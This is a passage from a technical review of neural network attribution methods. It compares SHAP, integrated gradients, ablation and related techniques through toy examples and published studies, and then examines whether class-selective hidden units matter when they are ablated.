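| Changing random sets of pixels (Sensitivity-N) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Once the network reacted to unfamiliar colours, insertion ranked the methods hardly better than a random ordering would. This supports the argument for retraining, though retraining brings back the problem that the new network may use different features.

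Few trained networks resemble this one. Its colour detectors are flat almost everywhere and jump between neighbouring whole numbers, which causes problems for gradient-based methods. The researchers confirmed some of the same patterns by eye in a trained VGG-16, but they had no true contributions to compare with in that network.

### How far the differences explain the results

Clark and colleagues found that a conspicuous pattern gets a high score whatever the network has learned. Shah and colleagues' results on their second dataset seem to contradict this. When the digit was always on top, the square was just as conspicuous and an edge filter would still mark it, but most methods left it out.

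The tasks probably explain much of this. If the digit is always on top, the lower half doesn't help a network classify the image, and the network can become insensitive to it. Cats and dogs can appear in the area that the watermark covers, so all of the networks in *Feature salience* would have benefited from responding to that area. A bright pattern there would then affect the output even if it had never been informative. If so, salience raises a feature's score only where the network is already sensitive. No one has tested this directly, but it would also explain why the watermark scored high for networks trained without watermarks.

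The results for SHAP are easier to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the scores identify a watermark that the network must use, and SHAP did this fairly well. Clark and colleagues tested whether the scores are lower for a watermark that carries no information, and Gradient SHAP's were only slightly lower. A method that marked every visible watermark could do well on the first test and badly on the second. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP gave the watermark a larger share of the attribution when the type was larger, and the methods did poorly with absent watermarks. Both findings suggest that visibility helped SHAP. But the watermark's share also grew as the network learned to use it, which would not have happened if SHAP responded only to visibility.

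The baseline explains much of what happened with reversed colours, and it determined whether integrated gradients passed in *AttributionLab*. It cannot explain the leakage in plain gradients, which have no baseline. A more serious gap is that only *AttributionLab* systematically checked the signs of the scores. Clark and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues used absolute scores throughout, and Shah and colleagues did so in nearly all their tests. In *AttributionLab*, Deep SHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Signed scores might separate informative watermarks from uninformative ones better than absolute scores do, but only if the method gets the signs right.

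## How the rankings of SHAP, ablation and other methods compare

Outside experiments with planted features, analysts rarely know which features a method ought to find, so many compare several methods and take it as a good sign when SHAP and integrated gradients rank the same features highest. Often the methods disagree, which Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) summarise such comparisons for tabular models in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*. They report that well-motivated methods often disagree about which features matter, and that there is no principled reason to prefer one ranking over another.

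The disagreement problem arises when different methods explain the same output differently. It is separate from the problem of a single method giving nearly the same map for different classes, and either can occur without the other. For example, excitation backpropagation is equivalent to LRP's z⁺ rule, so the two always agree, although their maps barely change with the class.

### Why the methods agree on linear models

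For a linear model f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ and baseline x′, four seemingly different methods give feature i the same score, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

- Gradient times input: the gradient is wᵢ everywhere, and the method multiplies it by the feature's distance from the baseline (with a zero baseline, by the feature's value).
- Integrated gradients: the average of a constant gradient is the same constant, so the product is the same.
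- Ablation: replacing xᵢ by x′ᵢ changes one term of the sum and leaves the others alone, so the output drops by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).
- Shapley values: adding feature i changes the output by this amount whichever features are already present, and an average of equal numbers is that number.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) states this result for a zero baseline and includes DeepLIFT among the methods it covers. Ancona and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that LRP's epsilon rule gives the same scores on a linear model if ε is negligible.

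Integrated gradients, ablation and Shapley values agree when the model is a sum of functions of single features, even if those functions are nonlinear, as in x₁² + 1.5x₂. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, all three give 1 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂. Gradient times input reverses this ranking, giving 2 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂, because the slope of x₁² at 1 is 2.

If exact integrated gradients, ablation and Shapley values give different results for the same output and baseline, some features must interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In practice, results also often differ because the methods use different baselines. Two methods can then rank features differently and both be correct for their baselines, even when the features don't interact. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, the input is (3, 4), and the features average 0 and 3 in the data. Gradient times input, which has an implicit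 baseline of zero, scores them 3 and 4 and ranks x₂ first. SHAP with the data as its background scores them 3 and 1 and ranks x₁ first.

The other cause is estimation error. For a network that predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs, Ancona and colleagues could compute exact Shapley values, using 262,144 evaluations per patient record. For images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, they had to estimate the values by sampling, which took about six million evaluations and four hours for 50 images. On the digits, Kernel SHAP approached the reference values more slowly than plain sampling did, so two estimators of the same Shapley values can give different rankings when users run fewer evaluations, as most will.

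Some trained networks are close enough to linear for the methods to agree. In the 2017 paper, Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network on film reviews, and all the methods they tested gave equivalent results. They concluded that each word contributed to the output almost independently of its context. The agreement was therefore evidence about how the network worked, but it didn't show that the top-ranked words were good evidence of a positive or negative review.

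### Two functions that reverse the ranking

Let three features all equal 1, with a baseline of 0. The table gives the scores for two small functions.

| Function | Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃ | Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃ | Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| min(x₁, x₂) + 0.7x₃ | Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| min(x₁, x₂) + 0.7x₃ | Ablation | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

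The maximum requires only one of x₁ and x₂, while the minimum requires both, as the threshold unit does. Shapley values split the 1 equally in either case. Ablation gives each feature 0 if either one is enough, and 1 if both are required. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders in both functions, so the Spearman correlation is −1 if tied features share their average rank.

An engineer can use the ablation ranking to find which single failure would do the most damage. For the function with the maximum, that is the loss of x₃. The Shapley ranking suits someone who wants to divide the output among the features, because the Shapley values for this function add up to the output, 1.3, while the ablation scores add up to 0.3.

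Neither ranking measures differences between classes. Suppose the horse logit is the function with the maximum and the cow logit is max(x₁, x₂) alone. Only x₃ favours horse over cow, and ablation ranks it first while Shapley values rank it last. If the horse logit is instead min(x₁, x₂) + 0.7x₃ and the cow logit is min(x₁, x₂), x₃ is still the only feature that matters to the choice, but Shapley values rank it first and ablation ranks it last. When applied to the horse logit alone, either method therefore finds the discriminating feature only by luck. When applied to the difference between the two logits, both methods give x₁ and x₂ a score of zero and give x₃ the same score.

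Integrated gradients give a third answer. The maximum has no unique gradient at exactly (1, 1, 1), so this comparison uses two nearby points. At (1.01, 1, 1), x₁ is slightly larger than x₂ along the whole line from the baseline, so integrated gradients give 1.01 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. At (1, 1.01, 1), they give 0 to x₁ and 1.01 to x₂. Between these points, the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ change only from 0.51 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.51. Ancona and colleagues argue for Shapley values partly because they have this kind of continuity, where nearly identical inputs get nearly identical scores. The values have to be accurate, though, because with only ten random orders, about one run in nine would put x₁ or x₂ below x₃ in the function with the maximum.

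### Removing several features at once

One could try to decide between the rankings by checking the scores against the change in the network's output when features are removed. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues formalised this check as Sensitivity-n, which requires that, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the drop in the output when all n are removed together. Ablation satisfies it for n = 1 by definition, and a complete method satisfies it when n is the total number of features.

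Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any n features to add up to the effect of removing them together. If features interact, one score per feature cannot satisfy this for every n. For example, in min(x₁, x₂) + 0.7x₃, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and removed features set to 0, removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output by 1. Scores of 1 and 1 match the effects of removing each feature alone, but they add up to 2 for the pair. The Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to the correct total for the pair but understate the effect of removing either feature alone.

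The researchers then measured how closely the methods satisfy the condition on trained networks. They drew a hundred random sets of features of each size and correlated the summed scores with the actual drops in the network's output. In every experiment, the correlation for ablation fell steadily as the sets grew. They recommend ablation for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for measuring the joint effect of many.

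On an image of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and ablation did not. Removing pixels in ablation's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, integrated gradients' order had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that no single pixel in the middle mattered much, because its neighbours were also empty, but that changing many of them together did. In a deletion test, ablation would therefore have scored better after ten pixels, and integrated gradients after fifty.

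### A decisive feature with a SHAP score of zero

Taking the replacement values from data produces another kind of reversal. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. The input to explain is (1, 1).

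With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are. Learning x₁ first therefore adds 0.25 and learning it second subtracts 0.25, so its SHAP score, the average of the two changes, is 0. Learning x₂ first adds 0.5 and learning it second adds nothing, so its score is 0.25. Yet when x₁ is 1, it alone fixes the output, whatever the value of x₂. Ablation with independent replacement gives the opposite ranking by absolute score, with −0.25 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

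Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Here x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not, and the researchers regard the SHAP scores as provably misleading. They propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the payoff to depend on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. For instance, if the payoff is 1 for a set that guarantees the prediction and 0 for any other set, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

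Another of their examples is a decision tree with three features, in which the only relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one scores −0.5. This example is less convincing because the tree returns the class labels 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the calculation averages them as if they were quantities, so renumbering the classes would change the scores. The model with two features doesn't have this weakness because its output is a quantity.

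Whether the zero is a fault depends on what one wants to know. It is correct as an average, since the effects of learning x₁ cancel over the two orders, but it would badly mislead someone who took it to mean that x₁ doesn't matter. The guarantee also has a drawback. It must hold for every possible input, including those that never occur, so in an image classifier the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the answer may be most of the picture.

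### Dictionary features in a language model

In trained networks too, how closely methods agree with one another can differ from how closely they agree with measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrites the model's activations at one layer as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary of 32,768. Each entry's strength in a given sentence is a feature.

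The researchers trained two probes to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative from these features. The first was linear and classified 76% of sentences correctly. The second was a small neural network that used only the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. It classified 74% correctly. The researchers then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to each probe's output.

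Integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP necessarily gave identical scores on the linear probe. On the neural probe, the Spearman correlation between the sizes of their scores was 0.80 for integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 for integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input. The size of the probe's weights for a feature had almost no correlation with the size of any method's scores (0.04 at most).

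Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects of features by changing them inside GPT-2 and recording how far the logit for "wonderful" moved relative to the logit for "awful" at the end of the sentence. Steering adds a fixed amount to a feature, scaled to its normal strength, and ablation sets the feature to zero. The table shows, for the neural probe, how the scores correlated with the size of these effects.

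| Intervention | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at the last word piece, 116 features | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Steering throughout the sentence, 116 features | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Ablation throughout the sentence, 20 random features | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.40 |

Only the two values of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The ablation row is very weak evidence either way, because with 20 features a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant. Among the 20 features with the highest positive SHAP scores, the correlation with steering effects was 0.77, but this was the only significant result of its kind and was not corrected for multiple tests.

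For each of 100 sentences, a larger experiment compared the effects of ablating about 20 to 40 high-scoring features with that sentence's SHAP scores and with SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Probe and features | SHAP for the sentence | SHAP averaged over sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear, active ones only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural, all | 0.35 | −0.22 |
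| Neural, active ones only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Among active features, a feature's average score did as well as its score for the sentence, or better. The score for the sentence looked much better only when inactive features were included. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing because it is already at zero, and only the score for the sentence reflects whether the feature is active. The researchers therefore concluded that the apparent advantage came from whether features were active.

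### What the dictionary experiment can establish

The scores explain the probes, but the ablation effects were measured on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, since people use such scores to learn about the language model, but it limits the conclusion about the methods. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP score in a sentence is exactly the change in the probe's output when the feature returns to its average, so the score must be faithful to the probe. Its weak correlation with the ablation effects must therefore come from differences in how the probe and GPT-2 use the same features, or from the way the experiment measured effects. The measure was rough. When the researchers deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the two logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases.

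There is a second problem, with the averaged scores. For the linear probe, the average over sentences is

Φⱼ = wⱼ · (mⱼ − μⱼ),

where mⱼ is the feature's mean over the 2,000 test sentences and μⱼ its mean over the 100 background sentences that serve as the baseline. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so mⱼ and μⱼ differ only by chance, typically by about a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. The sign of Φⱼ is then close to a coin toss. This is a severe case of the cancelling that makes analysts average absolute scores instead.

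The results fit this reading. The linear probe's weights predicted the direction in which steering moved GPT-2 with a correlation of 0.41, while the correlation for the same probe's averaged SHAP scores was −0.05. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. The formula suggests more narrowly that averaging destroys it when the scores are signed and the baseline comes from the same data. The size of Φⱼ keeps some information, because features with large weights and variable activity tend to get larger values even by chance.

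The same chance difference may have inflated the agreement between methods, because all three compared the test sentences with the same 100 background sentences. If the researchers averaged the neural probe's scores in the same way, as their notation implies, a feature whose background mean was far off by chance would get a large score from every method. Recomputing each method's scores with a separate background sample would show how much of the agreement remains.

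In a final test, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. The chance that a changed feature outranked a random one was 79%, against 52% when they deleted an emotional word instead. They infer that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. But the averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, did exactly as well on the insertions as the scores computed for each sentence. The insertions all had similar wording, so mostly the same features probably changed each time, and a fixed ranking could be enough to identify them.

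### Sleep recordings, freight and databases

DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP agreed closely on the ranking of recording channels in a sleep medicine study. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) gave eight professional scorers a network that marks arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, and used DeepLIFT to explain its output. To check that choice, they compared DeepLIFT with Gradient SHAP on one randomly selected arousal. They added up each method's positive scores in each channel, and the two channel rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93.

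Within channels, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP mostly disagreed about which moments were important. Their correlation over time was weak for most channels and moderate in only one. Whether the two methods agree therefore depends on whether a feature is a channel or a point in time. The 0.93 may also result from their shared baseline, since both methods scored each point by its distance from the same random noise. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline may produce artefacts in some channels.

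Both methods ranked the same three channels highest: muscle activity, abdominal breathing and left eye movement. None of these is a brain-wave channel, although clinical guidelines require every arousal to be visible in the brain-wave channels. The scores may well be right about the network, which one participant said relied on very different data from what a human scorer normally looks at. But anyone who relied on the two methods' agreement to learn what defines an arousal would have looked at the wrong channels.

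Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, compared SHAP with LIME on 5,964 shipments of medical supplies, each sent either by air or by land and sea. They trained six models on 47 features, then replaced each method's top five features with their average values. Replacing SHAP's top five changed the predicted probability of air freight by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features. When they drew the replacement values from the data instead, the changes were 19.3, 17.9 and 5.9 points.

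Random deletion is a weak baseline here because 38 of the 47 features indicate the destination country, so most random choices remove columns that are zero for nearly every shipment. The test shows that both methods find features the models use, but it doesn't show which ranking is better, or whether those features carry information about the mode of transport that other features don't.

SHAP and LIME also gave opposite signs to the same feature. For a shipment of test kits to Nigeria, the quantity ordered had a positive SHAP score and a negative LIME coefficient in most of the models. The two signs are compatible because LIME's coefficient is a slope and the SHAP score is a contribution. If the slope is −2 and the quantity is half a unit below average, its contribution is +1. The equality on linear models holds only for methods that multiply the slope by the distance from the baseline, and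 this version of LIME doesn't.

The top features by SHAP differed a lot between models. Balfaqih and Arief compared the models' top-five lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.44, or about three shared features out of five, and ranged from 0.11 to 1 between pairs of models. Correlations over all 47 features were between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because the models agreed on the many features that hardly matter. The models' accuracies all lay between 83.3% and 86.8%, so models with different top features can be nearly equally accurate. A feature at the top of one model's list may therefore not be needed to tell the classes apart.

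Levi-Yosefi and colleagues scored whole columns in relational databases, which spread their data over several linked tables. They used two kinds of network and a range of prediction tasks to compare ablation of single columns, two estimators of Shapley values (Kernel SHAP and random sampling), and a method that learns which columns to keep. Ablation and the Shapley estimators often ranked columns similarly, so the researchers suggest that ablation can often replace the much slower Shapley estimates. The method that learns which columns to keep differed more, probably because it looks for a set of columns that are sufficient together instead of scoring each column.

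The rankings agreed closely when the networks predicted a quantity and considerably less when they predicted a class. This may be partly because a probability levels off as the logit grows. Suppose two columns each add 5 to a logit. The probability is 0.99995 with both present, 0.993 with one and 0.5 with neither. Ablation gives each column less than 0.01, while the Shapley value of each is 0.25. Either column is enough for a high probability, as in the function with the maximum, even though the logit is linear. Average ablation scores would then mostly reflect rows on which the network was unsure, whereas Shapley values would also credit the columns behind its confident predictions.

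Levi-Yosefi and colleagues also score a column by the average absolute change in the prediction, and absolute values can make Shapley values and ablation disagree even on a linear model. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ and a row has the values 1 and −1. Setting either column to zero changes the prediction by 1, but setting both to zero changes nothing. If the payoff for Shapley values is the negative of the absolute change, both columns score 0, while ablation gives both 1. Absolute changes are also limited for classification because they don't show which class a column favours.

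### Why agreement says little about class differences

Agreement between attribution methods is usually not good evidence that they are right, because their errors are not independent. The methods explain the same output of the same network, often with the same baseline, and many use the same gradients. If that output doesn't match the reader's question, all the methods are affected in the same way.

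Attribution methods agree perfectly on linear models, yet they can all give high scores to features that do not discriminate between classes. In the husky example, four methods score canine shape as the largest contributor to the husky logit, although it contributes nothing to the choice between husky and wolf. In the example of a model that subtracts noise, the same four methods attribute the whole output to a feature with no class information. Adding more methods that reduce to weight times distance from the baseline would increase the number that agree without adding any evidence. Methods that share a black baseline likewise all give the black pixels of a black horse a score of zero.

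Agreement between methods is useful for checking software. Xie and Al-Moubayed confirmed that their three methods agreed on the linear probe to within about a millionth, and Balfaqih and Arief checked their own Kernel SHAP program against the exact formula for a linear model. A discrepancy in either case would have revealed a programming error or a poor estimate.

Disagreement between methods can be more informative than agreement. When exact Shapley values and ablation scores differ for the same output and baseline, the features interact. Ablation scores well below the Shapley values suggest that the features can substitute for one another, as in a maximum function, while scores well above them suggest that the network needs the features together.

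To find out whether a top-ranked feature separates two classes, an analyst has to change something the methods have in common. Explaining the difference between the two classes' logits, which takes only one method, tests whether the feature contributes more to one logit than to the other. Measuring how much information the feature carries about the class requires the labels, which none of these methods use when they score features in a trained network.

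## Class selectivity of hidden units and the effect of removing them

Researchers have compared class information with the effects of ablation most systematically in hidden units. They use the labels to measure how differently a unit responds to the classes, then remove the unit and record how much worse the network performs. If a network depends mainly on the units that separate the classes best, the two measurements should be positively correlated across units.

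### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure of class selectivity from neuroscience. If μ₁ is a unit's mean response to its preferred class (the class with the highest mean) and μ₂ is its mean response to all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

Suppose a unit's mean response is 6 to huskies, 3 to wolves and 1 to cats. Its mean response to the other two classes is 2, so its selectivity index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean response to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. In a convolutional network, a unit here is a channel, and its response is averaged over positions.

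Mutual information can rank the same units differently than selectivity does. With ten equally common classes, a unit that returns 1 for every picture of one class and 0 for all others has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.47 bits about the class. A unit that returns 1 for five of the classes and 0 for the other five has a selectivity of 0.38 but carries 1 bit. A unit that responds to one husky picture in a hundred and to nothing else also has a selectivity of 1 but carries about 0.003 bits.

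As with input features, neither measure depends on how the network uses the unit, so a unit can be perfectly selective and still have no effect if all its outgoing weights are 0.

### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how the test loss changed.

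For the digits, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information predicted the damage no better than selectivity did. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that using them to explain networks could be misleading.

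### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides what a unit does. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who planted watermarks in bird pictures.) In one of their networks, an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for "youth hostel" and by 15% for "bedroom". For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

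Averaging over classes accounts for much of the contrast. A loss of 23 percentage points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and a gain of one point in each of 23 other classes would cancel that loss. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on some classes improved slightly when they removed a unit, though these classes had no obvious connection with what the unit responded to.

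They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it damages overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the class affected most. The largest of 365 per-class drops in accuracy will usually be above zero even if removing a unit has only random effects, so as a control they rotated the layer's activations at random and removed one of the resulting directions instead of a unit. Removing these directions did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing units did.

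Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, were less impressed by the correlation between selectivity and the loss for the worst-affected class, which they put at about 0.22 in magnitude. This corresponds to roughly 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity does help predict which class will be most affected. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units' selectivity for each class. It correctly predicted the worst-affected class for only 38% of the units in two new networks, but this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

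### Removing units in groups

*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) removed many units in succession, starting with those that carried either the most or the least information about the class. It used fully connected networks trained on images of digits, images of clothing, and CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over at least 35 networks per setting.

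When all the units of a digit network were ranked together, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing units at random. When each layer was ranked separately, removing the most informative units generally did the most damage. The results differ because units in the first layer carry little class information individually, but the second layer needs them to compute anything useful.

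This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two first-layer units carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits of information, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two second-layer units carry 0.6 and 0.7 bits, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the unit that carries more information lowers accuracy more, but the Spearman correlation between information and accuracy loss over all four units is −0.6.

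Amjad and colleagues argue that this resolves the conflict with Morcos and colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlations layer by layer. They found no correlation in the later layers and a negative one in early layers. Batch normalisation may explain part of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, where it lowered the channels' selectivity and raised their mutual information. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

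Inactive units also strengthen the relationship between class selectivity and the effect of removal within a layer. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of 250 units were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others barely affected it. A ranking can therefore do well here just by separating active units from inactive ones, as SHAP did with the dictionary features in GPT-2.

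### Redundancy

The next layer of the same networks had 500 units. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones before the networks could no longer classify, although 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. Many of the units were therefore redundant, so removing any one of them can look harmless.

Suppose that for some picture the "husky" logit is 4 above the "wolf" logit, and two identical units each add 3 to the "husky" logit. Removing either unit alone leaves "husky" ahead by 1, so the predicted class stays the same. Removing both puts "wolf" ahead by 2. Each unit can be highly selective and informative even though removing it alone does not reduce accuracy on this picture. Similarly, ablation gives both features of max(x₁, x₂) a score of zero when they are equal.

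Removing groups of units can reveal that a class depends on them. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal lowered that class's accuracy the most. On average, the class lost 28% of its accuracy after five removals and more than 40% after ten, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. Because they chose the units by their measured effect, the experiment shows that a few units matter for a class, but it doesn't show that those units could have been identified by their selectivity.

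Training also affects how widely a network spreads class information across its units. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of a layer's channels during training, removing a single unit from that layer afterwards did much less damage to any class.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network whose other weights were trained alongside it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that ablation therefore can't show whether selective units are beneficial, or whether a network has to learn them. Fully accounting for redundancy wouldn't remove this limitation.

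They changed the training instead, using

loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean selectivity of the units).

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. An 18-layer residual network trained normally on Tiny ImageNet reached a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as after normal training. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% with α = 5. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost only about 2% of its accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 20.

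The penalty could move selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers. So the penalty did reduce selectivity in most layers.

These results show that a network can classify well with much less selectivity than it normally learns. A normally trained network may still rely on its selective units, because the penalised network has different weights and may solve the task in another way.

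### Selective units early in training

Ordinary training produces selective units, which is odd if they are largely unnecessary. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked these units while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three of the network's four main blocks, but stayed high in the last.

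In their ablations, removing the most class-selective channels from the first three blocks of the trained network did less damage than removing random channels, but removing them from the last block did more. In the first three blocks, removing selective channels did more damage early in training than later, though random removal was worse throughout.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in those three blocks with α = −20. Accuracy fell considerably if the penalty applied from the start, but hardly at all if it began after the first epoch. They suggest that selective units provide crude shortcuts while the network is still nearly linear, and later remain as remnants. However, strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also made the network much worse. Part of the penalty's harm may therefore come from disturbing early training rather than from losing selective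 units.

### Current vision and language models

The original finding seems to hold in a narrower form. Selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, especially before the last layers, but removing a group of units selective for a class often harms performance on that class. Direct replications in current large models are hard to find. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still lists the 2018 papers by Morcos and Zhou among its three closest predecessors, but it is about the size of weights.

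*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in a general-purpose audio model changed how the model classified musical genres, while silencing random neurons had no effect. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes a similar result for a transformer trained on brain recordings. Removing sparse-autoencoder features tuned to one orientation of a moving pattern reduced the decoding of that orientation, with little effect on others.

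Removing random neurons is a weak baseline, though. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) disabled 1% of the neurons in the middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 language models. Disabling random neurons reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while disabling the most active ones, chosen without considering what they responded to, reduced it by at least 20%. Removing selective units may likewise do more damage than removing random ones partly because selective units are more active.

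Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They used integrated gradients to score how much each channel of a ResNet-50 contributed to the top logit on 50,000 images, and trained an autoencoder to find groups of channels that contributed together. For each class, they removed the leading channels of the group most correlated with that class. They then repeated the procedure with activations in place of contributions.

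Both versions used correlation with the class, but the contribution scores also reflected each channel's effect on the output. With the groups based on contributions, fewer channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing the class. A channel can be very active on pictures of a class and still lower that class's logit, which its contribution shows but its activation does not. Melander and colleagues found the same advantage for contributions in a vision transformer, although removing channels was less effective there overall.

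Researchers studying language models more often train a linear probe than compute a selectivity index, but a direction that a probe can decode may have little effect on the model's output. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined how GPT-J, Llama and Pythia models do arithmetic. Of 337 cases covering its core concepts, 154 (46%) had a causal effect of at least 0.5 logits, and only 66 (20%) reached 1 logit. For example, a probe could decode the units digit of the answer, but the digit's average effect exceeded 0.5 logits in only two of the three models.

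Redundancy also complicates removal tests. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing a single direction doesn't establish whether a model needs the information it carries, since a newly trained probe may still find that information elsewhere in the activations. When the researchers erased the whole subspace carrying the information, so that no linear probe they trained could recover it, the models did depend on it. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that later layers can also compensate when neurons are removed from early layers.

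The replacement value may matter less than it once seemed. Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two replacements for groups of language-model neurons chosen by attribution, and the resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.80 or higher.

Units that respond selectively to a fault also may not be the ones that can repair it. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons selective for speckle, a grainy kind of noise, in a vision model that reconstructs radar images. Restoring only those neurons to their values on clean images did not improve the reconstruction.
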